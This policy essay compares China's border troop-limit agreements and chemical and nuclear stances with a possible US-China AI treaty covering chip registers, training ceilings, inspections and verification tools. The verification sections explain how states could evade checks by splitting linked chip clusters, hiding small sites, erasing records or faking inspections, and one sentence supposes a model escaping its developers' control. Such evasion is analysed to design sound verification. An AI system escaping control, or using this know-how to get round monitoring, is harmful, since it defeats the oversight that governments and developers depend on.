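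In August 2026 the two governments agreed to add two meeting points for senior commanders and two military hotlines. They also discussed how to improve understanding of the line "in appropriate areas", nearly thirty years after promising to exchange maps of all of it. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Eight Points of Outcomes and Consensus for the 25th Round of Talks* (2026) includes plans for expert talks on marking out part of the border, but the experts first had to agree on their terms of reference. In November, commanders spent nearly ten days trying to ease tension on the Arunachal frontier before winter, according to Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026).

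So two rivals can pull back without inspection if their leaders want to and each army can watch the other's posts. The arrangement is less secure than the northern one because it still sets no ceiling that a new build-up would clearly violate.

### Chemical weapons

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, the day after the Moscow signing. The convention is global, with 193 parties by July 2025 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025), and its inspectors work for an international organisation in The Hague. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, reports that they had carried out 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, more than in any other party. Of these,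 508 were at civilian industrial sites. The total is equivalent to about 25 inspections a year, six times as many as China receives under the border agreements.

China therefore does not need a regional format or equal strength to accept inspectors. The United States and Russia joined the convention with the world's largest chemical arsenals, while China said it had none. The rules were equal because every party had to end up with no chemical weapons. The convention also gave China something it wanted, since it obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. The inspections did not threaten any weapon China relied on. The case shows that China will open a large civilian industry to foreign inspectors on these terms, but not that it would open an important military programme.

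### Nuclear weapons

China has refused to exchange data on its nuclear forces with the United States or accept inspections of them. In the same white paper, the State Council Information Office says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary for each state, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most. It wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep, verifiable cuts first. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that China's nuclear forces were nowhere near the American or Russian level, and that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to a news report on the ministry's statement.

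There are small signs of movement. On 19 November Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but Xi did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first. He may have been softening the position, or only being tactful as the host.

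The gap in numbers cannot be the whole reason for China's refusal. Forces near the Russian border were also very unequal in 1997, yet China accepted an equal ceiling that it had no wish to fill, and it could do the same with warheads. The refusal probably has more to do with what inspection would expose. Russia could photograph most of what it learned from a list of barracks near the Amur, but a list of missile sites could help an enemy with eight times as many warheads plan to destroy China's force before China could use it.

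China is also expanding its arsenal, and a ceiling might restrict that expansion. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the white paper gives only a limited explanation of the build-up. If China still refuses inspection once its arsenal is much closer in size to the other two, its stated reason for refusing will look weaker.

### What four cases can show

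| Condition | Russia and Central Asia, 1997 | India, 1996 | Chemical weapons, 1997 | Nuclear weapons, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual parity | No | Rough at first, less since | No | No |
| Equal rules | Yes | In principle, but no numbers | Yes, zero for all | None agreed |
| Settled dispute | Mostly | No | No border involved | No, Taiwan is still disputed |
| Regional format | Yes | Yes | No | No |
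| Secrecy | Yes | No data to protect | Yes, for sensitive data | No data to protect |
| What inspectors see | Units and depots within 100 km | Nothing | Chemical plants and weapons sites | Nothing |

The chemical convention is enough to show that the regional format is not always necessary, and either of the agreements with inspectors is enough to show the same for actual parity. The Indian case shows that being neighbours and negotiating alone are not sufficient.

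The table cannot show that any condition *is* necessary. Equal rules and secrecy were present both times China admitted inspectors, but that is only two cases, and secrecy could hardly have appeared in the other two because the parties exchanged no data. A settled dispute distinguishes Russia from India, but so do the terrain, the arms trade and a shared dislike of NATO enlargement. Six present-or-absent conditions allow 64 combinations, and these cases cover at most four. The two cases in which China accepted inspectors are also not independent, because the same Chinese leaders made both commitments within two days.

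The talks between India and China could provide better evidence. If they agree on a stretch of the border and then begin to exchange data on the forces there, the lack of an agreed border was probably the main obstacle. If they mark the border and still exchange no data, the terrain and their distrust of each other would explain more.

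## What an AI agreement could declare, count and inspect

The border agreements work because officers can count tanks and barracks. Most of the AI agreements that researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026 rely on counting AI chips, which are processors built for the large calculations AI requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, explains why other things would be harder to count. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that nobody could keep track of them. Chips are expensive physical objects, and the most advanced AI systems need thousands of them.

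An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training is the calculation that sets or changes the weights, and the size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Chips are usually compared in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. An H100 does about a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) operations a second.

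*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with many mechanisms similar to those in the border agreements. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so, which is a much more drastic aim than keeping a border quiet.

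| Border agreements | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|
| Ceilings on troops and weapons | Ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations |
| Zone 100 km deep on each side | Every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, wherever it is |
| Tables of units every December | Register of chips, updated at least every 90 days |
| Ten days' notice of large troop movements into the zone | 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, which also needs approval |
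| Inspection on request, ten days after notice | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country |
| Sensitive points that the host may close | Less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites |
| Joint Control Group | Council of the United States and China, with a technical body under it |

### Ceilings on chips or on training

A direct copy of the 1997 ceilings would limit how many AI chips each country may have, and inspectors could check compliance by counting them. The draft treaty allows a cap on yearly chip production, but its main limits are on training. Runs above 10²² operations need approval, and runs above 10²⁴ are illegal. Limits on training address the danger more directly, because a model's abilities depend on how much training it has had, but they are much harder to check. A side with 3,810 tanks in the eastern section is within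 its limit however it uses them, while a country could break a training limit using chips it was allowed to own.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Four of them set a numerical limit on training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The limit chosen determines how large a secret site would have to be to break the rule.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations | Chance of finding the site from outside |
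|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Good, unless the owner hides it very well |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Fairly good, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Poor |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Very poor |

A low ceiling offers more protection against dangerous models but is far harder to verify. A thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed a ceiling of 10²⁴ in 12 days, whereas only a site large enough to attract attention could exceed a ceiling of 10²⁷ within a year or two.

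The border negotiators made agreement easier by setting the ceilings at about the level of the existing Russian force. The equivalent for AI would be a limit near the size of the largest training runs companies already carry out. The draft treaty's limit is well below that. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times what the treaty would allow.

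### A zone defined by size

In an AI agreement, the zone would cover data centres above a certain size instead of land near a border. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so that it would affect very few individuals. Baker and colleagues consider only sites with the power of thousands of chips, partly to keep inspectors away from small businesses and home computers.

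A company could avoid declaring its chips by splitting them into groups just below the threshold, much as China can keep divisions just outside the border zone. But a division would have to drive to the border before it could fight there, while groups of chips can work together from separate sites if the connections are fast enough. If the threshold were 10,000 chips per site, a company could link nine sites of 9,000 chips each and use 81,000 chips without declaring any.

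The draft treaty deals with this by counting linked chips as one group and banning owners from splitting groups to avoid the rules. Inspectors would then have to check cables as well as buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cautiously assumes that developers will learn to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, a threshold based on building size would miss much of that training.

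### Registers of chips

The draft treaty's register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips at each declared site, and how the chips are connected. Countries would have 120 days to compile it. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, much as the border inspectors matched the serial numbers of scrapped tanks.

The border agreement exempts weapons still in production, so neither side can compare the other's tables with what its factories make. For AI chips, the factories may be the best place to start counting, because so few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory these chips need, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a few dozen plants could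 record nearly every new chip before it reached a data centre. But China is building its own supply chain, so some of those plants would be Chinese.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. The first register would therefore probably be the least reliable, and a country that hid chips at the start could keep them hidden for years.

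### Undeclared sites

The right to request an inspection is useful only if a country can identify a site to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

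That is only one test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government were trying, outsiders could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues expect more from whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and records of who has held each chip, and treat inspections of suspected sites as a supplement.

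Once a site is under suspicion, the draft treaty requires the inspected country to open it within 24 hours, whereas the border protocol allows up to 17 days. Officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Nobody could remove 10,000 chips in a day under those conditions, but the staff could erase the site's records in minutes. The inspectors would then find an illegal data centre without learning what it had been used for.

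The procedure has a serious flaw, though. Each of these inspections needs the consent of every council member, at first the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The border protocol appears to give the host no such right, so it is probably stricter on this point.

### Secrets and disputes

Under the border agreements, the host of an inspection can close rooms too small to hold a tank, which works because its secrets and its weapons are separate. In AI, the secrets are often part of what has to be inspected. Checking whether a model obeys a rule requires testing the model, and its weights and training code are what its owner most wants to protect. The weights of even a very large model fit on a drive that an inspector could carry in a pocket.

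Under the draft treaty, a country planning a training run above 10²² operations would have to show the technical body's staff all the code and data, under supervision, and inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer visitors. An exemption like the one for Khabarovsk and Vladivostok would be far more dangerous in an AI agreement, because the whole violation could take place in a single exempt data centre.

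Baker and colleagues describe a less intrusive option, a small computing centre that both sides secure. The inspecting side would supply and run the machines. The inspected side would control the room and everything that left it, so it could bring in its model and let out only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". Harack and colleagues propose a similar arrangement. Some chips have security features meant to let one party test another's model without seeing it, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with the AI company Anthropic. But Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and its rival AMD's versions of such technology in 2024, so rival governments would have good reason not to rely on it yet.

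An AI agreement would need a faster version of the Joint Control Group to handle disputes. Under the draft treaty, a country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the case goes to the council, which can demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or, as a last resort, recommend the use of force against data centres. The border agreements contain nothing nearly that strong. But the council decides by consensus, so it could not rule against either of its two founding members, just as the Joint Control Group cannot rule against China or Russia.

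The group's members would also need different skills. They might have to work out whether an odd pattern in a data centre's power use was a fault, a change of software or a secret training run, whereas both sides in a dispute about six extra tanks can see the number. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to such doubts in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation and then a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned.

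### A declared site with 100,000 chips

Suppose that the United States declares a fictional data centre in Ohio with 100,000 H100 chips, and that seven Chinese inspectors have 24 hours to inspect it under the border protocol's rules. The chips sit eight to a server, so there are 12,500 servers. If each inspector looked at a different server every minute, the team would need about 30 hours just to look at them all.

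The inspectors would do better to take a sample, for example by choosing 300 serial numbers at random from the register and asking to see those chips. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were missing, there would be a 95 percent chance that the sample included at least one of them. The inspectors could also check that the power supply and cooling suit a site using about 100 megawatts, and look for rooms that are not on the plans.

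*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends similar checks for exported chips but warns that companies can fake inspections. It cites the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The team in Ohio should therefore ask to see some of the chips switched on and working.

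If the inspection succeeds, China learns that the declared chips are in Ohio and are the declared type, but not what they are being used for. A rack of chips looks much the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. At full speed, this site could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 2.8 hours. It could complete 85 such runs during the ten days' notice, then switch to harmless work before the inspectors arrived.

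To learn which computations ran, China would need a record of the site's work and ways to test that record. Suppose the operator declares that on one day the chips spent 60 percent of their time running a chatbot, 30 percent training an approved weather model and 10 percent idle. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of the weather model's training on computers they trust and check whether the results nearly match. They could also test whether the finished model only forecasts weather. Devices on the cables between chips could record samples of the traffic to help distinguish training from inference, since training moves far more data between chips with the methods of 2025. Power meters could show whether the chips declared idle were idle.

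Power meters precise enough for one treaty could be nearly useless for another with a lower ceiling on computation. The site can do about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day. If its meters were off by 1 percent, the operator could hide the work of 1,000 chips, enough for a forbidden run every 12 days under a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷, those chips would take 32 years to commit a violation.

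Most of these methods are not ready. The table follows the assessments of Baker and colleagues, apart from the one for physical inspection.

| Evidence | What it would add in Ohio | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Number, type and location of the chips | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Word of jobs missing from the record | Usable soon, but nobody knows how reliable |
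| Power and heat sensors | Whether the declared jobs explain all the activity | Would fit existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared jobs | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Repeating samples of the work | Whether the declared jobs really took place | Needs computers that inspectors trust and better tests for fakes |
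| Records signed by the chips themselves | Which code and data produced a model | A capable state could probably defeat current security features |

Engineers are still proposing alternatives to attaching a device to every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world instead. Inspectors would still have to interpret the records, which would not help them find undeclared chips.

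Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Scher and colleagues believe that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. These positions are closer than they sound, because the treaty would station inspectors at data centres permanently and require operators to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. A switched-off chip is almost as easy to check as a tank, because it uses no power and gives off no heat. But switching off the whole site in Ohio would idle about $3 billion worth of chips, at roughly $30,000 each.

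### Copies, distance and better algorithms

Occasional inspections can deter cheating on the border agreement because undeclared tanks are of little use unless they stay hidden for years. But a forbidden training run might last only hours or weeks. Afterwards the chips go back to legal work and the owner keeps the model, so inspectors who come a year later would find little evidence. An AI agreement would therefore need continuous records from declared sites.

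The violation would also be hard to undo. Inspectors can watch a surplus tank being cut up, but a model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, and no inspection could prove that every copy had been deleted. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and developers have already released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. The draft treaty bans further training on these models above 10²³ operations but does not try to recall them.

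Distance does much less to protect people from AI than from tanks. Moving a tank regiment back 100 kilometres gives the neighbour some warning, because the regiment has to return before it can attack. Moving a data centre 1,000 kilometres inland would give no warning, because a model trained in Ohio could run on computers in another country the same day. If the model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developers' control, the harm could begin anywhere, including in Ohio. A data centre's location matters mainly because inspectors have to get there. The draft treaty suggests that they should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours from an international airport.

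The greatest difference is that a fixed amount of computing becomes more useful every year. A ceiling of 3,810 tanks means much the same in 2026 as it did in 1997, but AI researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research found that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

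A ceiling would therefore have to keep falling to give the same protection. The Joint Control Group is supposed to meet every six months. If an AI body kept that schedule, the same chips would become about 1.7 times as effective between one regular meeting and the next. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the lower limits. But with each cut, smaller sites also become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the limits fall, while counting chips at factories and monitoring declared sites would keep working longer.

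Scher and colleagues would slow this trend by banning some AI research, but research is harder to inspect than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking training runs at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods. This might catch some cheats, because those with only a small secret data centre would want to use the large monitored ones as well. It would miss methods that researchers developed and used in secret. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given AI ability indefinitely, but they think verification could give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

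## Whether parity and a regional format could be reproduced for AI

An AI agreement would require terms that both the United States and China accept, as well as better monitoring tools. On the old Soviet border, equal rules helped China accept inspectors, and the small regional format kept outsiders away. Both would be harder to arrange for AI, because American computing capacity is many times China's and a regional agreement without the United States would leave out most of what needs limiting.

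### How unequal the two countries are

The United States and China are closest in model quality. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones. The gap in hardware is much wider. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had most of the world's AI supercomputer performance, with China second.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI data centres with the world's largest. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies roughly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

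The gap in chip production is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and American export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. The power figures below come from the Horinger estimate and from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

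| Measure | China | United States | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of a leading site (Horinger, Colossus 2) | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Computing capacity of the same sites | 81,000 H100-equivalents | About 1.2 million | 7% |
| AI chips made in 2026 (Huawei, Nvidia) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| Computing capacity of those chips | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million | 4% |

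The last two rows compare companies, not countries. Nvidia sells chips around the world, and China also has other makers' chips, some of them smuggled.

China's share varies so much because Huawei's chips are slower and use more power for the same work. The unit an agreement uses for its limits could therefore matter as much as the depth of the border zone did in 1990. If each site were limited to 100 megawatts, then at the efficiency of these two sites, the American one could have about 120,000 H100-equivalents and the Chinese one about 48,000. A limit of 100,000 chips per site would be even more lopsided, since the average Nvidia chip made this year does the work of more than six of Huawei's. A limit in H100-equivalents would treat the two countries alike, at least on paper.

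### Which side would refuse

The usual objection to an AI agreement is that the weaker side will not accept limits that keep it behind. If the United States and China both froze their computing capacity at current levels, the same rule would apply to both, but China would be agreeing to stay behind. China already refuses nuclear talks partly because its arsenal is smaller. It would probably also see a freeze as another form of the US export controls, except that it would have agreed to the restrictions.

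The objection is strong, but a freeze would also stop the United States from extending its lead. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and it expects the gap in performance per chip to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold by next year. If those forecasts are right, China could lose less from a freeze than the United States would.

Chinese leaders may not believe the forecasts, or may think they can wait. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of usable fast memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But in January 2026 several Chinese technology leaders played down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

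In public, Washington has been more clearly reluctant than Beijing. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In November he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xi gives up little by taking this position as long as nobody proposes a numerical limit.

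The border agreement suggests that equal ceilings depend on whether the stronger side can accept them. Russia, the stronger side near the border, could do so because it was already cutting its army. The United States would be the stronger side in an AI agreement, but it is expanding its AI capacity as fast as it can.

### High ceilings, bans and delays

Setting the ceilings high, as the border negotiators did, would work less well for AI. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued under an agreement limiting each site to 5 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site would reach the limit in early 2028, about 15 months from now. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will then have 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of the limit.

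China could easily accept that ceiling, but in practice it would bind only the United States. If the two governments kept raising it to stay ahead of American construction, it would limit nothing. A high ceiling could still be useful protection against one enormous jump in scale, much as the border ceilings mainly rule out a large build-up. But a fixed ceiling is much easier for shrinking armies to stay under than for an industry that doubles in size every few months.

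An agreement could instead ban dangerous activities without limiting total capacity. Both governments might promise, for example, not to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, or not to train a new model on the largest scale until it had passed agreed safety tests. China could then build as many chips as it liked. Such an agreement would be closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same ban to every member.

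The two governments also come closest to agreement here. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said they should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Nine days earlier, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had talked of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". A company could not tell from either phrase what it would have to stop doing. A ban specific enough to change behaviour would usually affect the United States first, because American companies would reach the forbidden point sooner. It would also require inspectors to examine models and training records, which is technically harder than counting chips and exposes more secrets.

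Obligations could also start at different times. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allowed developing countries to delay their cuts by ten years. China has similarly demanded that the largest nuclear arsenals shrink first. An AI agreement could create such a delay without naming any country by setting a threshold for computing capacity. If every site above 500,000 H100-equivalents had to admit inspectors, the rule would cover Colossus 2 today and probably no site in China.

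American politicians would object, with some justification, that Chinese officials could inspect a site in Tennessee while Americans could inspect none in China. Lowering the threshold to 50,000 would add the Chinese site at Horinger. With an equal quota of two visits a year, each side would then have something to inspect, although the United States would list far more sites. Russia accepted a similar imbalance in 1997, when China had few weapons near the border to inspect.

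A register of chips would raise a problem that declaring tanks did not, because some of the chips China would have to list reached it in breach of American export controls, and their serial numbers could lead investigators to the smugglers. Secrecy rules like those in the border agreements would not help, since the United States would itself receive the list. It would probably have to promise not to use the register to enforce its export controls, which Congress might not accept.

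China would also worry about exposing weakness, as it did in the 1990s. Some of what it would want to hide is already known. Epoch AI used satellite images showing cooling fans turning and cars parked outside to work out when one of the buildings at Horinger opened. The national total is much harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts an estimate, but expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible figure of its own. Washington would therefore learn more than Beijing from an exchange of data, since American companies already disclose a good deal about their sites.

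### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Xi and Trump met three times between May and November 2026. In September their negotiating teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

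Bessent expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would mean sharing methods, but neither side would have to show the other its results or models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Under the 1996 border agreement, by contrast, a government that receives a question has seven days to answer.

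The dialogue was due to meet in November. When a reporter asked on 8 October about the date and who would attend, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs referred the question to the responsible department. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit does not mention a session, but it reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The AI talks could develop within that plan.

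None of these Chinese statements mentions exchanging data on AI or admitting inspectors. On 28 September the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI and said China was ready to continue its dialogue with the United States. The lack of any mention of inspection is weak evidence that China would refuse it, because China's 1998 defence white paper did not mention the border inspections either.

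Some Chinese experts have gone further than their government. In September 2024, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and several Chinese colleagues joined Western scientists in Venice in signing a statement that called for research into ways for states to check one another's claims about AI safety. The signatories did not speak for Beijing, but they show that the idea has support among respected scientists in China. State media have also given some attention to practical proposals. For example, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion at the Brookings Institution in Washington.

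Sceptics can fairly say that a dialogue and a hotline limit nothing, but supporters can answer that limits often come later. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement limiting strategic arms in 1972. On the Chinese border, ten years passed between the first talks and the first inspection. But AI may change too much in ten years for that pace to be useful.

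### Two countries, a region or the world

The border agreements were regional because the danger they addressed was local. Tanks near the Amur threatened people living along the river, and Russia and China could remove that threat themselves. An AI agreement has no such obvious set of members, so every possible format leaves out an important party.

| Format | Are both leading AI powers in it? | Attraction for China | Main gap |
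|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Yes | Equal status and no outsiders | Chip factories and data centres in other countries |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | No | Familiar partners and no American inspectors | Nearly all advanced computing outside China |
| A Pacific group similar to APEC | Yes | Taiwan can take part without being treated as a state | Europe, and any tradition of binding rules |
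| World AI Cooperation Organization | Apparently not | Headquarters in Shanghai and wide support from poorer countries | The United States |
| A new United Nations treaty | Possibly | The central role for the UN that China wants | Speed |

An agreement within the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation would be closest to the border model and probably the easiest for China to accept, though it would also achieve the least. Kazakh inspectors could visit the data centres at Horinger, but Chinese inspectors would find little of comparable size in Kazakhstan. The agreement would not bind American companies either, so China would have no reason to limit its own AI under it. The organisation might be useful for a trial in which two members each opened one data centre to inspectors and tested ways of counting chips.

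A Pacific format deserves more attention. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Russia. Taiwan also belongs, under the name Chinese Taipei, because members formally take part as economies rather than states. APEC's members have most of the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. However, APEC works through voluntary commitments and has never carried out inspections, so its value would be as a model for an AI agreement's membership.

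The AI institution China has proposed is global. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia and Kazakhstan, two of China's partners in the border agreements. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi called it an answer to the Global South, meaning the world's poorer countries. The organisation's stated aims are cooperation, fair access and safe development. Xinhua's summaries of the founding agreement mention no limits on AI and no inspections.

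A handful of countries and companies own most of the chips, and they could agree on limits much faster than 190 governments could, given that negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the opening conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He is right as a matter of fairness, since people everywhere would suffer from a disaster.

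Governments were meanwhile forming groups that left out one or both leading powers. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call of November 2026, a set of voluntary promises on AI safety. The same month, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about that agreement, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected to closed, exclusive circles and to drawing ideological lines in AI.

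A bilateral agreement is probably the best place to start, because it includes the two governments whose consent matters most and fits China's long-standing preference for talks between equals without outsiders. It would become weaker over time as companies moved their work to countries outside the agreement, so the two governments would need a way to add members later.

### A Joint Party for AI

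The United States could form a group like the Joint Party with the countries that host American data centres or supply its chips. China would then deal with a single counterpart, and an American company could not avoid the limits by training its model in a Persian Gulf country.

Sharing a ceiling would be harder than it was in 1997. Suppose each side were allowed 20 million H100-equivalents, with American sites using 18 million and sites in partner countries using the other 2 million (these figures are invented). If a Gulf state then wanted to build a site of 1 million, another member would have to switch off the same amount. Russia and the Central Asian states rarely faced such choices, because none of them was trying to expand. The American group would need internal rules for dividing the allowance, and probably a market for trading it.

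China might also see the group as a disguised military alliance. It accepted the Joint Party because the four members had recently been one country and had inherited one border. The members of an American group would have no such shared history, and the group would look much like the exclusive circles that China's foreign ministry complains about. China could respond with its own group, perhaps drawn from the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization, but that would formalise the world's division into two blocs.

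The arrangement could still help with Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all the advanced processors. China would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state, but if the American side took responsibility for reporting all chips made by its partners, Beijing could receive the Taiwanese figures without Taiwan signing. The World Trade Organization dealt with Taiwan's status in a comparable way, admitting it as a "separate customs territory" in January 2002, a few weeks after China joined.

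### Chips, Taiwan and the missing border settlement

Russia and China had settled most of their border, so neither had to worry that a promise about tanks would weaken its claim to land. For AI, the closest equivalent would be an agreement on who may buy which chips. American chip controls restrict what China can build, and China wants them lifted. Until that dispute is settled, each side will see any limit the other proposes on AI as an attempt to gain an advantage in it.

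The dispute was far from settled in late 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips at the time of the November summit. The two countries' trade truce was due to run only until 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new chip restrictions and changing politics in Washington to test the improvement in relations. In contrast, negotiators had no expiry date to watch in the border treaties of 1991 and 1994.

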